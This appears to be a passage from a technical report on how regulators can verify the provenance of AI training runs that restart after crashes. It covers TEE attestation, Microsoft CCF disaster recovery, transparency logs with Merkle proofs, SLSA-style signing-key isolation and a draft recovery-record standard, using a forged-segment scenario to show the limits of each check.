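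A single "pass" would hide the difference between the evidence for B and the evidence for C. Nikolaichuk's draft requires verifiers to separate what the issuer asserts, what the verifier has established and what the verifier cannot check. For segment C, the regulator can establish that the signatures are valid and that the record is in entry 55, but has only the operator's assertion that server 2 crashed. If the record gives only the hash of an attestation and nobody has kept the attestation itself, the regulator can't check it. The developer should therefore archive the full attestations, along with the certificates and approved measurements needed to check them years later.

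### How a Microsoft ledger service replaces a lost identity

A ledger or key service that runs in TEEs can lose its own keys, and an outsider then has to link its old identity to a new one. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which is used in products such as Azure Confidential Ledger, has a procedure for this. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes how CCF runs a service on several TEE machines, called nodes, on behalf of members who don't have to trust one another.

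In CCF, all approved nodes share the service's private key and keep it only in TEE memory. Each node also generates its own key, which it never shares and which the service key certifies. A node that crashes has to rejoin with a new node key instead of resuming from its disk, because its saved state might be out of date.

This works as long as a majority of nodes survive. If every node fails, the service's private key is gone too. The members and the operators who run the machines then start a disaster recovery:

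1. The operators collect the surviving copies of the ledger and choose the one with the highest signed entry number. In the example in Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery*, they prefer a copy that reaches entry 243 to one that reaches 203.
2. A new node restores the public entries from this copy and generates a new service key.
3. A member signs a proposal to open the new service. It contains both the old and the new service certificate.
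4. The members vote. Under the default rules, more than half must approve.
5. Members submit their shares of the key that unlocks the ledger's private entries. Once enough shares have arrived, the new service can decrypt those entries.
6. The operators send the new certificate to all users.

According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, the recovery proposal includes the old and new service certificates to ensure that members recover the right network, to help auditors and to avoid forks. If an operator starts two recovery networks from one ledger, each has its own certificate, so a vote to open one does not open the other. CCF also will not start from a snapshot of the service's state unless the old service certificate endorses the node that signed the snapshot.

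In CCF, the new key endorses the old one, the reverse of a chained key. Microsoft's *Verifying Transactions* explains that, since version 2.0, receipts can include certificates in which the current service identity endorses earlier ones. A user who trusts the new certificate can then verify a receipt issued before the disaster. But these endorsements do not prove that the old service approved the new one, because any new key can sign a statement about an old public key.

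The members supply the missing approval through signed votes for the new service, which an auditor can check using the members' certificates in the old ledger. Microsoft's *Built-in Maps* lists other evidence in the ledger, including each node's attestation and public key, the previous service certificate, the number of recoveries and the last signed hash of the old ledger. In development version 6.0.0-dev2, Microsoft added endorsements that each cover a range of transactions. The code rejects a chain of endorsements unless each range begins directly after the previous one ends.

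Segment C is in a similar position, since segment B cannot sign for it. The developer could have several parties approve a statement that names both B's old key and C's new one. If the developer, the cloud provider and the regulator each have one vote, the developer needs one of the others to agree. But if the developer controls two of the three votes, the regulator's vote makes no difference.

A CCF recovery may also lose entries that the old service had committed. Howard and colleagues present the change of identity as a warning to users that this may have happened. Microsoft describes the same risk for its Signing Transparency Ledger, a CCF service that records software signatures. A malicious operator could start the successor from an early part of the ledger, dropping the later entries.

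If the training ledger were a CCF service, the operator could try to recover it from a copy that ends at entry 41. If the members approved the recovery, entry 42 would be free again, and the forged segment B′ could take it. Microsoft recommends two checks, which it attributes to a draft standard, *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026). After a change of identity, users should confirm that the new ledger still includes the entries they hold receipts for. They should also follow every change of identity in the ledger's governance entries and question any unexplained ones.

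A regulator who kept the receipt for B's takeover would find that the new ledger no longer contains it. One who first looked after the run ended would see that a recovery had taken place, but would have no receipt to compare with the ledger. The regulator should therefore collect receipts throughout the run.

### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is an append-only record that outsiders can audit. The training ledger determines which successor gets the next entry, and a transparency log lets people other than the operator see the result. One service can be both the ledger and the log.

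The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The log signs the root. To prove that an entry is in a tree of n entries, it supplies at most

ceil( log2 n )

further hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. A sixty-day run with 8,640 saves and three takeovers has 8,643 entries, so a proof needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof shows that a later tree only adds entries to an earlier one. The regulator can use it to confirm that nobody rebuilt the log between two visits.

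Nikolaichuk's draft, dated 28 August 2026, applies such a log to recoveries. It builds on RFC 9943, which sets out an architecture for transparency services, and RFC 9942, which sets out a format for their receipts, both from June 2026. After each recovery, a party called the Recovery Authority signs a statement containing the hash of the recovered data, the TEE's measurement, a reference to the attestation results, the outcome and a link to the previous recovery. Anyone who knows the run's identifier can then list all its registered recoveries in order.

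The draft recommends registering failed recoveries as well. For a training run, this would show the regulator that servers 6 and 7 had tried to take over before server 3 succeeded. It also recommends getting the log's receipt before releasing the recovered data, since an attacker could otherwise use the data and then prevent the registration. However, this means a log outage can delay a restart. Using several logs reduces this risk, but ordering guarantees do not carry over between logs.

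A receipt proves only that a specific party registered a specific statement at a specific position in the log. It doesn't prove that the recovery happened, that the recovered data matches the original, or that anyone checked the attestation. An attacker who steals the Recovery Authority's key can register well-formed statements about recoveries that never happened.

A log also can't reveal segments that nobody registers. The developer could try several data mixtures in private copies and use the best one in the official run, and the log would still show one succession from A to B to C.

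A party that operates the log alone can show different people different trees. The regulator might see B's record in entry 42 while a customer sees the record for B′, and both would receive valid proofs. They would discover the split only by comparing signed roots, either directly or through independent witnesses. Microsoft runs its signing log in TEEs to make such a split harder, but acknowledges that an attacker who compromised the TEE platform could produce divergent branches.

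Developers may object to a public log because a list of recoveries is also a list of outages and possible security incidents. Nikolaichuk suggests a private log, or a pseudonym in place of the run's identifier:

pseudonym = HMAC-SHA-256( issuer's secret, run identifier )

HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key. If a run's entries are listed under a pseudonym computed with HMAC from the run's identifier, only people who know both the secret key and the identifier can find them. The developer would have to let the regulator link the pseudonym to the run, and changing the secret key during the run would split the entries between two pseudonyms.

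### Keep the signing key away from the training code

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a security framework for software builds, has a rule that also suits training. At its third build level, user-defined steps must not be able to access the key that signs the build's provenance, the record of how the software was made. Otherwise, a malicious build script could sign a false record.

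The user-defined steps in a training job include the training script, the data loaders, any custom GPU code and the libraries they import. If the run signing key is in the same process as this code, a flaw in any of it could let an attacker copy the key.

| Where the key is | What compromised training code can do |
|---|---|
| In the training process | Copy the key and sign anything, even after the job ends |
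| In a virtual TPM outside the guest operating system's reach | Request signatures while it runs |
| In a coordinator on a separate confidential VM | Send false requests, which the coordinator can check |
| In a key service | Send false requests through the coordinator, which the service can also check |

Only the first location breaks the SLSA rule. For a large run, the coordinator is a good choice because it can check each request without making every signature depend on an outside service. It should build the manifest itself, read the epoch and previous checkpoint from the ledger, and refuse to sign two checkpoints for the same step and epoch. If it signed any hash the training process sent, that process could get false records signed even though the key itself was protected.

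The attestation for the signing key now comes from the coordinator's TEE, but the training takes place on other servers. A regulator who checked only the coordinator's measurement would learn nothing about the training software. The coordinator should therefore verify the attestations of all the GPU servers and put their measurements in the segment record.

If the coordinator on server 4 signs for all three segments with one key, it must still create a new record at each takeover, because an unchanged public key does not show when server 2 replaced server 1. The key changes only if the coordinator loses it or the customer replaces it.

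### Training-provenance systems and restarts

Existing systems can connect a trained model to evidence from TEEs. Laminator produces hardware-attested statements about a model's properties, including how it was trained. Atlas connects the stages of a machine-learning pipeline with signed metadata, optionally supported by TEEs and transparency logs. Neither appears to specify how a successor proves its right to continue a run after a crash, or how a verifier would reject a second successor.

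Their statements could still be useful within a segment. Suppose such a system issued one statement for segment B and another for segment C. The regulator could check that the segments fit together by comparing the hash of the output in B's statement with the hash of the input in C's. But B′ could also have a valid statement with A's output as its input, so the regulator would still need the ledger to find out whether the run accepted B or B′.

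Nikolaichuk's draft addresses recovery directly, but it covers the recovery of stored data in general, not the details of resumed training. The Recovery Authority asserts the links between recoveries. If a new record skips an earlier recovery, a verifier must report the gap, but the draft does not require the log to reject the record. A training run would still need a rule that allows each segment only one successor.

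As of August 2026, nobody had implemented the draft's recovery record. Nikolaichuk's related prototype had no production users and did not yet verify attestations. None of the 26 attestation files from its tests contained a nonce from a verifier, so an attacker could replay them. The prototype did restore a byte-for-byte copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, between data centers in Ohio and Ireland. This shows that a model file can survive the move, but not that an interrupted training run can continue with its optimizer state and signing identity intact.

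### Continuous keys do not show what the job computed

A run could pass all eight checks and still have trained on the wrong data. Suppose the developer promised to exclude a set of medical records. The approved software reads its list of data files from storage after it starts, so the list does not affect the measurement. If the developer adds the medical records to the list, the software trains on them, and the segment's key signs the resulting checkpoints as usual.

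If the segment record included hashes of the data list and configuration, and the measured software refused any file that did not match, the regulator would know which data the software accepted. But a bug could still make the software skip half the files or apply the wrong update to the weights, and the signatures would look the same.

The signatures on the checkpoints at steps 52,000 and 53,000 show that both were signed with the run's recognised key. They do not prove that the run correctly performed 1,000 training steps between the two checkpoints. To check this, the regulator could inspect the source code, rebuild it to confirm that it produces the approved measurement, and recompute some of the steps.
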